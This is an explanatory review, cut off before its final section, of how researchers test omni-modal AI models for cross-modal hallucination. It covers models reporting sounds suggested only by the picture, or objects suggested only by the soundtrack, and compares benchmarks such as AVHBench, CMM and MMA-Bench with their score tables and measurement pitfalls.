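# Mismatched sound and picture: tests of cross-modal hallucination in omni-modal AI models

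## How omni-modal models take in sound and picture, and what counts as a cross-modal hallucination

Omni-modal models are language models that take in video, audio and text together and answer in words. Many papers call them audio-visual language models. The model receives a video as two streams, the picture and the soundtrack, which agree in most recordings. When they disagree, models often report a sound that only the picture suggests, or an object or event in the picture that only the soundtrack suggests. Researchers call this a cross-modal hallucination.

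Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) drew up a street scene in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* to illustrate an error they met often. A blue car is in view and a woman is walking her dog, but neither the car nor the dog makes a noise. The only sound is the siren of an ambulance off-screen. When a user asks the model to describe what it sees and hears, it mentions a car engine and a barking dog and leaves out the siren. Only the engine and the barking are hallucinations. The missing siren is an omission, though for a self-driving car it would be the worse mistake.

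### From clip to words

Engineers build most omni-modal models around an ordinary language model, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Sound and picture have to become vectors of the same kind before the language model can use them.

A vision encoder takes frames sampled from the video, divides each one into small patches and produces a vector for every patch. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives one frame per second as the default sampling rate, so a hammer blow can fall between two frames. Several recent Gemini models also have a mode that loads stretches of the video, or a transcript of the audio, as the question requires.

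The audio encoder starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Qwen3.8-Omni, a recent model from Alibaba, computes a new column of this chart every 10 milliseconds, then compresses the chart sixteenfold, which leaves one audio token for every 160 milliseconds (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Omni*). A ten-second clip yields about 62 audio tokens, and a short bark covers perhaps two or three.

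Adapters, which are small trained networks, then project both encoders' output into the language model's own space. After this step, a patch of fur, a fraction of a second of barking and the written word "dog" are all vectors of the same length. The model interleaves the picture and sound tokens in time order, and the user's question joins the same sequence. The Qwen models also write timestamps into the sequence as plain text because, according to the earlier *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), marking time only through position numbers left those numbers too thinly spread in long videos.

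From here on the system works as any language model does, one token at a time. Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, write the step as

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid v, a, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the video, $a$ the audio, $x$ the text of the question, $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written so far, and $\theta$ the model's trained parameters. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one from that distribution.

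This expression doesn't tie words about sound to $a$. The model can write "barking" because there is a dog in $v$ or because there is a bark in $a$, and the finished sentence doesn't show which. The preceding words matter too, since "barking" is likely to follow "a dog" whatever the clip contains.

Training does little to teach the model to separate sound from picture. Qwen Team first fitted the encoders to a frozen language model, using images with text and audio with text. It then trained the whole system on about 2.5 trillion tokens, including about 0.3 trillion from video with sound. In ordinary recordings, the sound mostly matches the picture.

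### Two directions of error, and two errors that resemble them

In a video-driven audio hallucination, the model reports a sound because its usual source is visible, though the soundtrack does not contain it. In an audio-driven video hallucination, the model reports something as visible because it can be heard, though the picture does not show it. Both terms come from *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for these hallucinations. Its question about a silent object in view is "Is {object} making sound in the audio?", and its question about an object that is heard but not seen is "Is {object} visible in the video?"

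Leng and colleagues give an example of each direction. In one clip, a hammer is visible while a person talks and birds chirp, and models report the sound of hammering. In another, thunder rolls over a village under dark clouds, and models report visible lightning when none appears.

A model that answers a question about a sound incorrectly may have misheard the sound rather than been misled by the picture. One way to check is to ask again without the picture. Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, where the standard example is a model that reports meowing because it sees a cat, although the soundtrack contains only quacking ducks. They reran the questions that two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o-2.6, had answered incorrectly with both sound and picture present, this time withholding the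 competing stream. Between 52.9% and 74.4% of the wrong answers became correct on questions from Leng and colleagues' benchmark, and between 31.9% and 46.2% did on AVHBench.

So more than half of the AVHBench errors remained after the stream that was supposed to have caused them was removed. Those errors look more like mishearing or misseeing, or a habit of answering yes. The share of errors that were corrected probably somewhat overstates how many the removed stream had caused, because any change to a wrong answer on a yes-or-no question makes it right, even if the change is due to luck.

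The other error that resembles a cross-modal hallucination is a guess from the text alone. Leng and colleagues use a video of finger skateboarding, in which a hand wears tiny shoes. When they ask whether the model saw shoes worn on feet, it says yes because shoes are usually worn on feet, though neither the picture nor the sound suggested this. Blurring the video distinguished this error from the one in the hammer video. As the researchers blurred the hammer video more, the false "yes" about hammering became less likely, as expected if the picture was causing it. Blurring the skateboarding video made the false "yes" more likely, since the model had less visual evidence to counter the association it had learned from text. These are single clips, so they show how to tell the two causes apart but give little evidence of how common each one is.

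Test writers can also screen out such questions beforehand. The instructions for writing items in *C³PO* (2026), another benchmark for omni-modal models, rule out any question that a model could answer using only common sense, only the sound or only the picture.

### Why ordinary videos hide the fault

When a question is about a dog, a dog in the picture is usually barking. A model that predicts the likely sound from the picture will therefore be right most of the time, and an ordinary test will count its correct answers as hearing.

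For *VGGSounder*, Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) had people go through about 15,000 ten-second clips from a widely used collection and mark whether what each label named was visible, audible or both. More than a quarter of the labels were audible but not visible, and only a tiny fraction were visible but not audible. A model that guesses the sound from the picture will therefore almost always be right on these clips, while one that guesses the picture from the sound will be wrong much more often. This makes video-driven errors harder to detect than audio-driven ones in natural footage. The labels skew these figures because they mostly name events that make a noise, such as dog barking or playing a drum kit. A parked car would probably get no label, so silent objects are surely more common in real footage than the tiny fraction suggests.

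The same agreement between streams affects training. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, point out that a model asked which instrument is playing can get the answer from the image and still receive the full reward. This shortcut is penalised only when the sound and picture conflict, for example when the model is shown a cello but hears a trumpet.

Wen, Mo and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect in *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026), their study of edited soundtracks. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who tested him, reports in *Clever Hans* that with large blinders on, the horse answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans gave the right answer 90% to 100% of the time when the questioner knew it, and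 at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not. He was watching for a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made without noticing when he reached the right number.

Whenever the horse Hans performed in public, the correct number and the jerk of the head came together, so no number of successes could show which one he was using. Pfungst had to separate the two completely. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and Hans kept trying to peer round the edge, yet some observers concluded from tests like these that he did not need to see anyone. Tests of omni-modal models use the same method with sound and picture. But Hans could not count at all, whereas Mi and colleagues' reruns suggest that models can often identify a sound once the picture is removed.

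### When following the other stream is fair

Using one sense to interpret another is normally a good idea, and it would be odd to count every instance as a failure. What matters is the question. Ma and Lin speak of the designated modality, meaning the stream or streams that a question refers to. "Is there a cello sound?" designates the soundtrack. "Is there a cello in the entire video?" designates the picture, and "Is the cello in the video always playing?" needs both. For a question about sound, their requirement amounts to

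$$p(A \mid Q, \text{sound}, \text{picture}) = p(A \mid Q, \text{sound}, \text{any other picture})$$

where $Q$ is the question and $A$ the answer. Changing the picture should leave the probability of each answer where it was.

Many real requests are joint, meaning that they need both sound and picture. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), which sorts user requests by the stream they depend on, gives the example "Which of these instruments makes that sound?" One question in *EgoSound* (2026), a benchmark of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, is what happens after a rustling sound. The strongest models matched the rustle to a blanket being adjusted and answered that an attendant lays it over a passenger's lap. Here the picture helped the models interpret the sound correctly. When the best of these models received only the audio, its results on joint questions fell markedly.

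If a user asks what is going on in the street scene, "an ambulance is probably nearby" is a useful answer, because the siren is good evidence for it. "An ambulance is visible" would be a hallucination, and so would "a dog is barking" in reply to a question about what can be heard.

Ma and Lin's equation is arguably too strict for ambiguous sounds. A hiss may come from a stream or a cat, so a sensible listener would look before answering, even if the question mentioned only the sound. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving such sounds out of its benchmark. It also asks about the picture and the sound separately for each mismatched clip. If a clip shows a dog and plays the sound of a cat, "Which animal is this?" has no right answer, and a verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned" does not show what the model took from either stream.

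### The test designs

Researchers have five main ways of getting the two streams to disagree, or of finding places where they already do.

- With unedited clips, they look for ordinary videos in which something visible is silent or something audible is out of view, and ask about that thing.
- A swap replaces the soundtrack with one from another clip, so that the model sees one source and hears a different one.
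- A mute silences the soundtrack, and the test is whether the model still reports sounds.
- A shift moves the soundtrack earlier or later, so that the thud no longer coincides with the fall, and the model has to notice.
- Contradictory speech sets a speaker's words against the picture, usually to see whether the model will report as visible something that the speaker only mentioned.

Speech has its own test design because a bark or a siren is evidence of something happening now, whereas speech can also refer to things that are not. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *SVHalluc*, a benchmark built from narrated cooking videos, that a cook can talk about dough she rolled out earlier, burgers she will grill later, or something that never appears. Speech and picture can therefore differ even in unaltered footage, and a model that assumes everything mentioned is on screen will make mistakes.

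For other sounds, researchers edit clips partly because natural examples are scarce. Selvakumar and colleagues swapped soundtracks because, they note, clips in which every sound comes from out of view occur naturally but too rarely for a large test. Kim and colleagues used 1,106 real videos and 1,030 with swapped sound.

A model that calls every video out of sync would get full marks on a test made only of shifted clips, so careful studies also include the unedited videos as controls and score both. Yes-or-no questions need a similar balance to guard against yes-bias, the tendency to answer yes whatever the input. In AVHBench, "no" is the right answer to exactly half of the 5,302 questions, so a model that always says yes scores 50%.

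## Questions about sounds and objects in ordinary videos

The simplest way to test for audio hallucination is to give a model an unedited video and ask what it hears. Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024), in *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, did this with Video-LLaMA, an open model from 2023, and 1,000 videos from a public test set. They asked the model "What do you hear?" about each video and marked by hand which answers described something that was not in the soundtrack. About a third of the answers did (332 according to the paper's abstract, 323 according to its main text).

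Some of these answers got both the object and the action wrong, such as a baby crying in a clip with no baby. Others named the right object but the wrong action, such as a woman playing a harp when the clip included a woman but no harp playing. The most common error was naming the right action but the wrong object, mostly with musical instruments. The model reported a trumpet when a tuba was playing, and it often replaced less common instruments with a piano, a violin or drums.

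Nishimura and colleagues think that the model was ignoring the sound and answering from the picture. Their examples only partly support this. The crying baby wasn't in the picture either, and reporting a trumpet instead of a tuba could come from mishearing, misseeing or a habit of naming common instruments. The researchers did not repeat the question with the picture removed. Video-LLaMA was also an awkward choice of model because, as Kim and colleagues later pointed out, its developers had trained it without audio data. It therefore had little besides the picture and its knowledge of language on which to base an answer.

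The same study tested programs for detecting the hallucinated answers automatically. These programs score how well a sentence fits a recording, without receiving the picture. Without further training, one program flagged 84% of the hallucinated answers, but only 38% of its flags were correct. After training on 400 of the hand-marked answers, it flagged 91%, and 85% of its flags were correct. It still confused a lawnmower with a tractor, an error that seeing the picture would have helped it avoid.

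### How AVHBench sorts a clip

A person has to mark open-ended answers, so later benchmarks mostly use yes-or-no questions. To write these questions, researchers must know what each clip contains. Kim and colleagues sorted the contents of each AVHBench clip into things that are visible and making a sound, visible but silent, or audible but not visible.

The short clips came from two public collections, AudioCaps and VALOR, whose captions already describe the sounds. A tagging program listed the objects in the picture, and GPT-4 compared the caption with the tags. GPT-4 counted a sounding object in the caption as visible if it was also tagged, and as out of view if it wasn't. Tagged objects that made no sound according to the caption were classed as silent.

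In Kim and colleagues' example, a man is talking on screen, a car and a road are visible but silent, and a bird is chirping off-screen. Fixed rules turn this information into yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is yes to "Is the man making sound in the audio?" and no to both "Is the car making sound in the audio?" and "Is the bird visible in the video?"

The automatic steps made many mistakes. In one clip the tagger reported a plane that wasn't there, and GPT-4 then listed it as a visible but silent object. Human annotators first corrected the sorting, then three of them checked the finished questions and decided each answer by majority vote. To test the annotators' attention, the researchers falsified about a tenth of the answers given to one of them, who caught nearly all the false ones. All three annotators agreed on 94.4% of the questions, and by the end they had changed about 20%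 of the answers. A benchmark built the same way without the human check could therefore have wrong answers to about one question in five.

The finished benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Wording | Size | "Yes" is correct if | "No" is correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-driven video hallucination | "Is the {object} visible in the video?" | 1,136 questions | the object is heard and seen | the object is heard but not seen |
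| Video-driven audio hallucination | "Is the {object} making sound in the audio?" | 2,290 questions | the object is seen and heard | the object is seen but silent |
| Audio-visual matching | "Are the context of video and audio matching?" | 1,876 questions | the soundtrack is the original | the soundtrack comes from another video |
| Audio-visual captioning | "Describe what you see and hear." | 1,106 captions | (free answer) | (free answer) |

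There are 5,302 yes-or-no questions, and together with the captions they cover 2,136 videos. The preprint's introduction still gives an older count of 5,816 questions, but the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has the corrected number.

### The first results, from 2024

Kim and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They asked each hallucination question under three conditions: the model received both the picture and the sound, only the one the question was about, or written descriptions of both instead of the video. Two specialised models wrote the descriptions, PLLaVA for the picture and LTU for the sound. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

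| Model | Visible? Both streams | Visible? Picture only | Visible? Captions | Making sound? Both streams | Making sound? Sound only | Making sound? Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-InstructBLIP | 18.1 | 46.0 | 60.7 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 59.8 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 50.3 | 52.6 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 57.8 |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1 | 50.0 | 67.2 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| ChatBridge | 52.9 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 61.1 |
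| PandaGPT | 58.5 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 61.3 | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| OneLLM | 53.7 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 44.3 | 59.6 | 62.6 |

With both streams present, most of the models scored close to chance. The scores far below 50 probably come from answers that were neither yes nor no. The researchers allowed up to five attempts, and a model that still gave no clear answer would lose the point. Some of the largest gains from removing a stream belong to models that started well below 50, so those gains may reflect more answers in the required form as well as less distraction.

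Removing the distracting stream raised 11 of the 12 scores, and captions raised all 12. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model at the core of these systems handles sound and picture together poorly and does better with text, which is more familiar. A simpler explanation for the caption result is that the captions may have described the clips more accurately than the tested models could perceive them. PLLaVA and LTU, which wrote the captions, scored 81.5% on visibility and 67.2% on sound when they answered the questions directly, higher than all six omni-modal models given both streams. Captions also made the models less likely to answer yes. Video-LLaMA's share of yes answers to the sound questions fell from 100% to 41%, perhaps because it is easy to answer no when a sound, such as a car engine, is missing from a written list.

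A later experiment fits the simpler explanation. In *TAC*, Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026) built a system that first describes the soundtrack on its own, with start and end times for every sound. A second model combines this description with the video frames, and a text-only model answers the questions from the result. With Gemini 3 Pro answering, the system scored 76.6% on AVHBench's sound questions and 81.7% on its visibility questions. When the same Gemini 3 Pro worked from captions by two older omni-modal models, it scored only 46.2% on the sound questions with Video-LLaMA 2 and 41.4% with Video-SALMONN 2, so turning a video into text does not help much if the text is wrong.

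### What a model scores by always saying yes

Video-LLaMA answered yes to every matching question. The correct answer was yes for half of the 1,876 questions, so the model got 938 right.

Besides accuracy, Kim and colleagues report three measures that are common in classification. Precision is the share of a model's yes answers that are correct, here 938 out of 1,876, or 50%. Recall is the share of true yes questions to which it answers yes, here 938 out of 938, or 100%. The F1 score combines the two:

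$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

A model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 of 66.7, while one that guesses at random gets 50. OneLLM had the best accuracy of the six models on this task, 60.1%, but its F1 was 64.6, lower than that of always answering yes. PandaGPT answered yes to only 17% of the questions. Its accuracy was 51.2%, about the same as Video-LLaMA's, but its F1 was 27.0, less than half of Video-LLaMA's, even though neither model could tell a matching soundtrack from a swapped one.

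Both at least have an accuracy near 50%, but accuracy doesn't show whether a model tends to answer yes or no. Showing that requires separate scores for the yes and no questions.

### CMM and its two measures

Leng and colleagues built their benchmark around such a pair of scores. It has the same name as their paper, *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, or CMM for short, and they published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Leng and colleagues define perception accuracy (PA) and hallucination resistance (HR) as

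$$\text{PA} = \frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{questions whose answer is yes}} \qquad \text{HR} = \frac{\text{correct "no" answers}}{\text{questions whose answer is no}}$$

Perception accuracy is the same as recall, and F1 leaves out hallucination resistance. If a model answers yes with probability $q$ whatever the clip contains, its perception accuracy will be $q$ and its hallucination resistance $1-q$, so the two will add up to 100%. Only the amount above 100% is evidence that the model can tell present things from absent ones.

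CMM has six subsets of 200 clips. Each clip has two questions, one about something present and one about something absent. Two subsets test one stream's influence on the other. In the visual-dominance subset, the question is "Did you hear [event] in the audio?", and the absent event belongs to a visible but silent object. In the audio-dominance subset, the question is "Did you see [object/event] in the video?", and the soundtrack suggests the absent object. The researchers took the clips for the "no" questions from AudioCaps and checked them by hand. The other subsets cover associations learned from text, such as shoes on feet, and things that often occur together in training data, such as birdsong and trees.

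The scores from 2024, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Visual dominance: PA | Visual dominance: HR | Audio dominance: PA | Audio dominance: HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.5 | 34.0 | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.0 | 36.5 | 90.5 | 86.5 |
| Reka Core | 35.6 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GroundingGPT | 99.5 | 1.0 | 98.5 | 23.5 |
| FAVOR | 89.0 | 21.5 | 92.0 | 43.5 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 90.0 |

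All six models were worse at denying absent sounds than at denying absent objects. Leng and colleagues suggest this is because developers have far more visual than audio training data, and because even datasets of video with sound focus on what is visible.

GroundingGPT and Reka Core did little better than guessing whether a sound was present. Guessing would make a model's two scores on sound add up to about 100, and theirs added up to 100.5 and 105. GroundingGPT answered yes to almost every question about sound, while Reka Core answered yes much less often, which gave it a respectable hallucination resistance of 69.4%. VideoLLaMA2, with a total of 137.5, was the only one of the six models whose answers clearly depended on the audio.

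### Telling a misleading picture from a habit of saying yes

AVHBench's sound questions cover only visible objects, some of which make a sound and some of which don't. A model that ignores the soundtrack and checks only whether the object is in the picture will therefore answer yes every time. A model that answers yes to any question at all will give the same answers, so the answers can't distinguish these two faults.

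Removing the picture separates the two explanations. A model that relied on the picture should now answer yes less often, while one with a general yes-bias should answer yes about as often as before. With only the soundtrack, Video-LLaMA answered yes to 86% of the sound questions, roughly as often as it had with the picture.

An appendix to the AVHBench paper has results for stronger models from 2024. Kim and colleagues give their accuracy and their share of yes answers, and because exactly half of the questions have yes as the correct answer, CMM's second measure can be worked out from these (in percentage points):

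$$\text{HR} = \text{accuracy} - \text{share of yes answers} + 50$$

VideoLLaMA2 was more likely to answer yes when it had the picture as well as the sound. With both, it affirmed 86.6% of the sounds that were present and denied 61.8% of those that were absent. With the sound alone, it affirmed 76.4% and denied 83.1%. Removing the picture therefore raised accuracy on absent sounds by about 21 points and lowered it on present sounds by about 10, while overall accuracy rose from 74.2% to 79.8%.

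Google's Gemini Flash, by contrast, falsely reported sounds almost as often without the picture as with it, so visual dominance does not seem to explain most of these errors. With the picture, it affirmed 94.7% of the present sounds and denied only 31.3% of the absent ones. Without the picture, the figures were 94.3% and 36.1%.

CMM's results are consistent with this for both models. On its audio-only clips, VideoLLaMA2's hallucination resistance was 94.0%, compared with 75.5% when a visible object suggested a sound that wasn't there. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only slightly higher without a picture (39.5%) than with a misleading one (36.5%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored much lower without a picture (14.5%) than with one (34.0%). The comparison is rough because the clips and questions differ. The audio-only questions also had their own difficulties, such as asking about barking when a dog only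 whimpers. Still, a low score on a "visual dominance" test is weak evidence of visual dominance unless the same model does better without the picture.

In *AVI-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal test on many more models. The benchmark's 14 tasks range from locating the source of a sound to matching a recording with an image. Two of the tasks test for hallucination, one about sounds and one about visible things, with 250 questions each. The researchers report that most models did better on these two tasks once they removed the stream that caused the conflict.

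The paper's own table of results doesn't really support this. Of the 27 models it covers, 14 did better on the visual questions without the sound, and 13 did better on the sound questions without the picture, which is half of the 54 comparisons. Five models scored under 30% on the sound questions when they received only audio, including GPT-4o, which fell from 64.8% to 27.2%. Scores that low on yes-or-no questions suggest that these models failed to handle a request without a picture, not that the picture had been helping them. Excluding those five, 13 of 22 models improved on the sound questions, which is not a large majority.

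The effect varied greatly between models. Removing the picture raised VideoLLaMA2's score on the sound questions from 70.0% to 86.8% and Baichuan-Omni's from 54.4% to 72.4%. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on the benchmark overall, fell from 80.8% to 79.2%, a difference of four questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 77.6% to 75.8%.

That small loss and the result of the reruns by Mi and colleagues could both hold if the picture misleads the model about some sounds and helps it recognise about as many others. The reruns covered only questions that Qwen2.5-Omni had answered wrongly, whereas AVI-Bench's score also reflects questions that a model answers correctly with the picture but wrongly without it.

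### Sounds in first-person video

Footage from a wearable camera makes a harder test. The picture shakes and hands block the view, so the sound often carries information that the picture lacks. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about 300 such clips for *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*. They distinguished foreground sounds, which the wearer's actions cause, from background sounds such as wind or music.

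Qwen2.5-Omni was the best of their four models. The paper's abstract gives its accuracy as 27.3% on foreground sounds and 39.5% on background sounds, but these figures cover only questions about sounds that were absent. On sounds that were present, the model scored 56.2% and 63.4%. The other three models were also more accurate about present sounds than absent ones.

The low figures are not comparable with scores on AVHBench, because about half of the questions were open-ended and many of those assumed that the sound was present. A typical one is "Where is the hissing sound coming from?", asked about a kitchen where nothing is frying. To answer correctly, the model has to reject the question. When the researchers asked where the music was coming from in a video without music, Qwen2.5-Omni suggested a speaker on the bed, a phone or a radio, and VideoLLaMA2 named the person's handbag. VideoLLaMA2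 may have taken the handbag from the picture, but the false premise that music was playing came from the question. Models that accept false premises in questions about text would probably accept them here too, so the test does not separate that fault from cross-modal hallucination.

The answer key is also less reliable than AVHBench's. To identify the sounds in each clip, the researchers had Qwen2.5-Omni caption the audio, and a language model then combined the captions with human notes on what the wearer was doing. Qwen2.5-Omni was also one of the models tested, so its own captions helped determine the correct answers. If it missed a faint hiss while captioning, the key could list the hiss as absent. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand, but mainly to remove repetitive and badly worded ones.

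One result that doesn't depend on the answer key comes from a clip with digging tools in view. When asked to describe the sounds in the clip, VideoLLaMA2 gave nearly the same description with the soundtrack as without it. Both descriptions included the sound of digging, and the one given with the soundtrack also mentioned a barking dog that wasn't there.

### The newest scores

Both benchmarks are still in regular use, partly to evaluate proposed remedies. *Devils in Question Relay* (September 2026) and *MAD*, for instance, each test a way of reducing these errors without retraining the model. The former also gives scores for two Qwen models with no such method applied. The next table compares these scores with the 2024 results from Kim and colleagues and Leng and colleagues, and with the caption-based system from Kumar and colleagues. All figures are percent accuracy. For the 2024 models,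 the CMM figure is the average of perception accuracy and hallucination resistance.

| System | AVHBench: making sound? | AVHBench: visible? | CMM: visual dominance | CMM: audio dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 (scored 2024) | 74.2 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemini Flash (scored 2024) | 63.0 | 83.3 | 57.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (scored 2026) | 73.0 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B (scored 2026) | 77.0 | 76.6 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
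| TAC captions with Gemini 3 Pro (scored 2026) | 76.6 | 81.7 | not given | not given |

Models have improved less since late 2024 than one might expect. Qwen3-Omni is clearly better than the older models on CMM's questions about sound. It also scores higher on those questions than on CMM's questions about objects, the reverse of what Leng and colleagues found in every model they tested. But it is less than three points ahead of VideoLLaMA2 on AVHBench's sound questions. The old Gemini Flash still has the best score in the table on both benchmarks' questions about visible objects.

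The most recent figures come from *WeMM-Video* (2026), a November report on a family of open models. It gives a single accuracy for all of AVHBench's yes-or-no questions, including the matching task. The 9-billion-parameter WeMM-Video model reached 80.0%, MiniCPM-o 4.5 79.2% and Qwen3-Omni 74.5%. Size seems to matter little, since the smallest WeMM-Video model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 74.3%, about the same as Qwen3-Omni with 30 billion. If Qwen3-Omni scored the same on the two hallucination tasks as it did in September, it would have scored around 70% on the matching task.

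People find such questions easy. Wang and colleagues gave six people a selection of tasks from AVI-Bench and let them replay the clips. The six averaged 99.5% on the sound questions and 97.0% on the visual ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.8% and 86.4%. The November figures are for fairly small open models, and the largest closed models may well be closer to the human scores by now.

Most of the recent results are a single accuracy per task, so they don't show whether the remaining errors are false yeses or false noes. Ma and Lin also report the share of yes answers next to each AVHBench accuracy. This is useful when they retrain a model, because its accuracy rises on objects that make a sound but falls by a few points on silent objects, and the overall score would not show that fall.

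### What the questions leave out

A yes-or-no question mentions a sound or object that the model might not have brought up itself. In the street scene with the parked car and the ambulance siren, a model might say it hears a car engine only when asked about one. Another model might deny hearing the engine when asked but still include it in a description. The missing siren is even harder to catch this way, because a test with questions only about the car and the dog can't reveal that the model left it out.

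AVHBench's captioning task is meant to cover free descriptions, which are difficult to score. Two of Kim and colleagues' three measures compare the wording of the model's caption with that of a reference caption. A caption can lose points for an omission or an unusual choice of words, while one false sound in an otherwise good sentence may lower the score only slightly. The third measure has GPT-4 judge accuracy, which is more relevant here. ChatBridge scored highest on this measure but only 32.8% on the sound questions. Marking by hand, as Nishimura and colleagues did, is still more direct.

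Both kinds of hallucination question also need only one stream. PLLaVA, which has no access to sound, outscored all six original omni-modal models on the visibility questions. An omni-modal system could get a high score by passing every question about sound to a component that never receives the picture. That would be a sensible way to avoid these errors and would work well for a user who wants to know whether a dog is barking, but it would not help with a request that needs sound and picture together. The matching task is the only yes-or-no task in AVHBench that needs both, and scores on it have been lower. The best of the six original models reached 60.1%, and the caption-based system with Gemini 3 Pro reached 61.6%, about 15 points below its score on the sound questions.

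Kim and colleagues deliberately used only environmental sounds and left out what people say. Their clips last about ten seconds. The benchmark has no questions about when a sound starts or stops, so a dog that barks once and then sits quietly in view counts as a dog that makes a sound.

AVHBench only partly tests models on ordinary videos, because nearly half of its clips have swapped soundtracks. Kim and colleagues' tables combine real and altered clips into one score. If a model did well on the real clips, where a guess from the picture is usually right, but badly on the altered ones, the published accuracy would fall between the two.

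## Videos with another clip's soundtrack: which stream the answer follows

Swapped soundtracks are most informative when researchers score them separately and ask about each stream in turn. Suppose a video shows a church bell and plays a dog barking. A model that answers "church bell" has followed the picture, and one that answers "dog" has followed the soundtrack, lucky guesses aside. Asking what the model sees and then what it hears gives four possible pairs of answers:

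| "What do you see?" | "What do you hear?" | What the model followed |
|---|---|---|
| Church bell | Dog | The stream each question was about |
| Church bell | Church bell | The picture both times |
| Dog | Dog | The soundtrack both times |
| Dog | Church bell | The wrong stream each time |

With either question alone, two of these cases would be indistinguishable. A model that always names what is on screen answers the picture question correctly, so its error shows up only on the sound question.

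### How MMA-Bench chose its clips

The fullest test of this kind is MMA-Bench, which *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* introduced in November 2025. Its two questions are "Which class best describes the visual content of this video?" and "Which class best describes the sound in this video?", each followed by a list of sound classes to choose from.

Both questions have a clear answer only if the original clip showed one thing making one sound. The researchers started with 20,371 clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube videos labelled by sound. One clip can have several labels; a clip of a dog may be labelled "animal", "domestic animals, pets" and "dog". The researchers reduced AudioSet's 527 classes to 61 by merging classes that differed only slightly and dropping sounds such as alarms, which often have no visible moving source. They then removed clips that still had several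 labels, which left 3,518.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Omni for the next round of filtering. For each clip, they asked it whether the object was clearly visible and whether its sound was clearly audible. They asked each question twice, once with only the relevant stream and once with both. The 1,102 clips that got four yeses went to two human reviewers, who rejected clips with loud background music, intelligible speech or a source that didn't move. A clip stayed only if both reviewers approved it.

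This left 658 clips in 49 classes. The researchers made one copy of each with a soundtrack from a randomly chosen different class, for a total of 1,316 videos. The clips are unusually clean, so faint or ambiguous sound is unlikely to explain a wrong answer.

### Results on matched and swapped clips

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Picture question: matched | Picture question: swapped | Sound question: matched | Sound question: swapped |
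|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |
| ChatBridge | 51.6 | 54.7 | 41.6 | 7.1 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |

Every model did much worse on the sound question after the swap, but the effect on the picture question varied. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 18 points on the picture question and 21 on the sound question, so each stream interfered with its answers about the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite lost less than a point on the picture question, but its score on the sound question fell from 59.2% to 4.0%.

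With 49 options, a model that guesses at random will be right about 2% of the time. A model that always names what the picture shows will score zero on the sound question for swapped clips, because the new soundtrack always comes from a different class. A score of 1% to 4% is compatible with either habit, so the matched clips are needed to tell them apart. A guesser would get about 2% there too, whereas a model that follows the picture would do well. Flash-Lite's 59.2% on matched clips rules out guessing. PandaGPT's 13.1% is above chance, but so low that its 1.2% on swapped clips is weak evidence of which stream it followed.

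The newer Qwen3-Omni beat Qwen2.5-Omni by 16 points on the picture question for matched clips, but was 11 points behind on the sound question for swapped clips. It had been well ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni on the yes-or-no sound questions in Leng and colleagues' benchmark. Perhaps Qwen3-Omni can check for a sound that the question names, but takes the obvious answer from the picture when it has to name the sound itself.

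### What black frames and silence add

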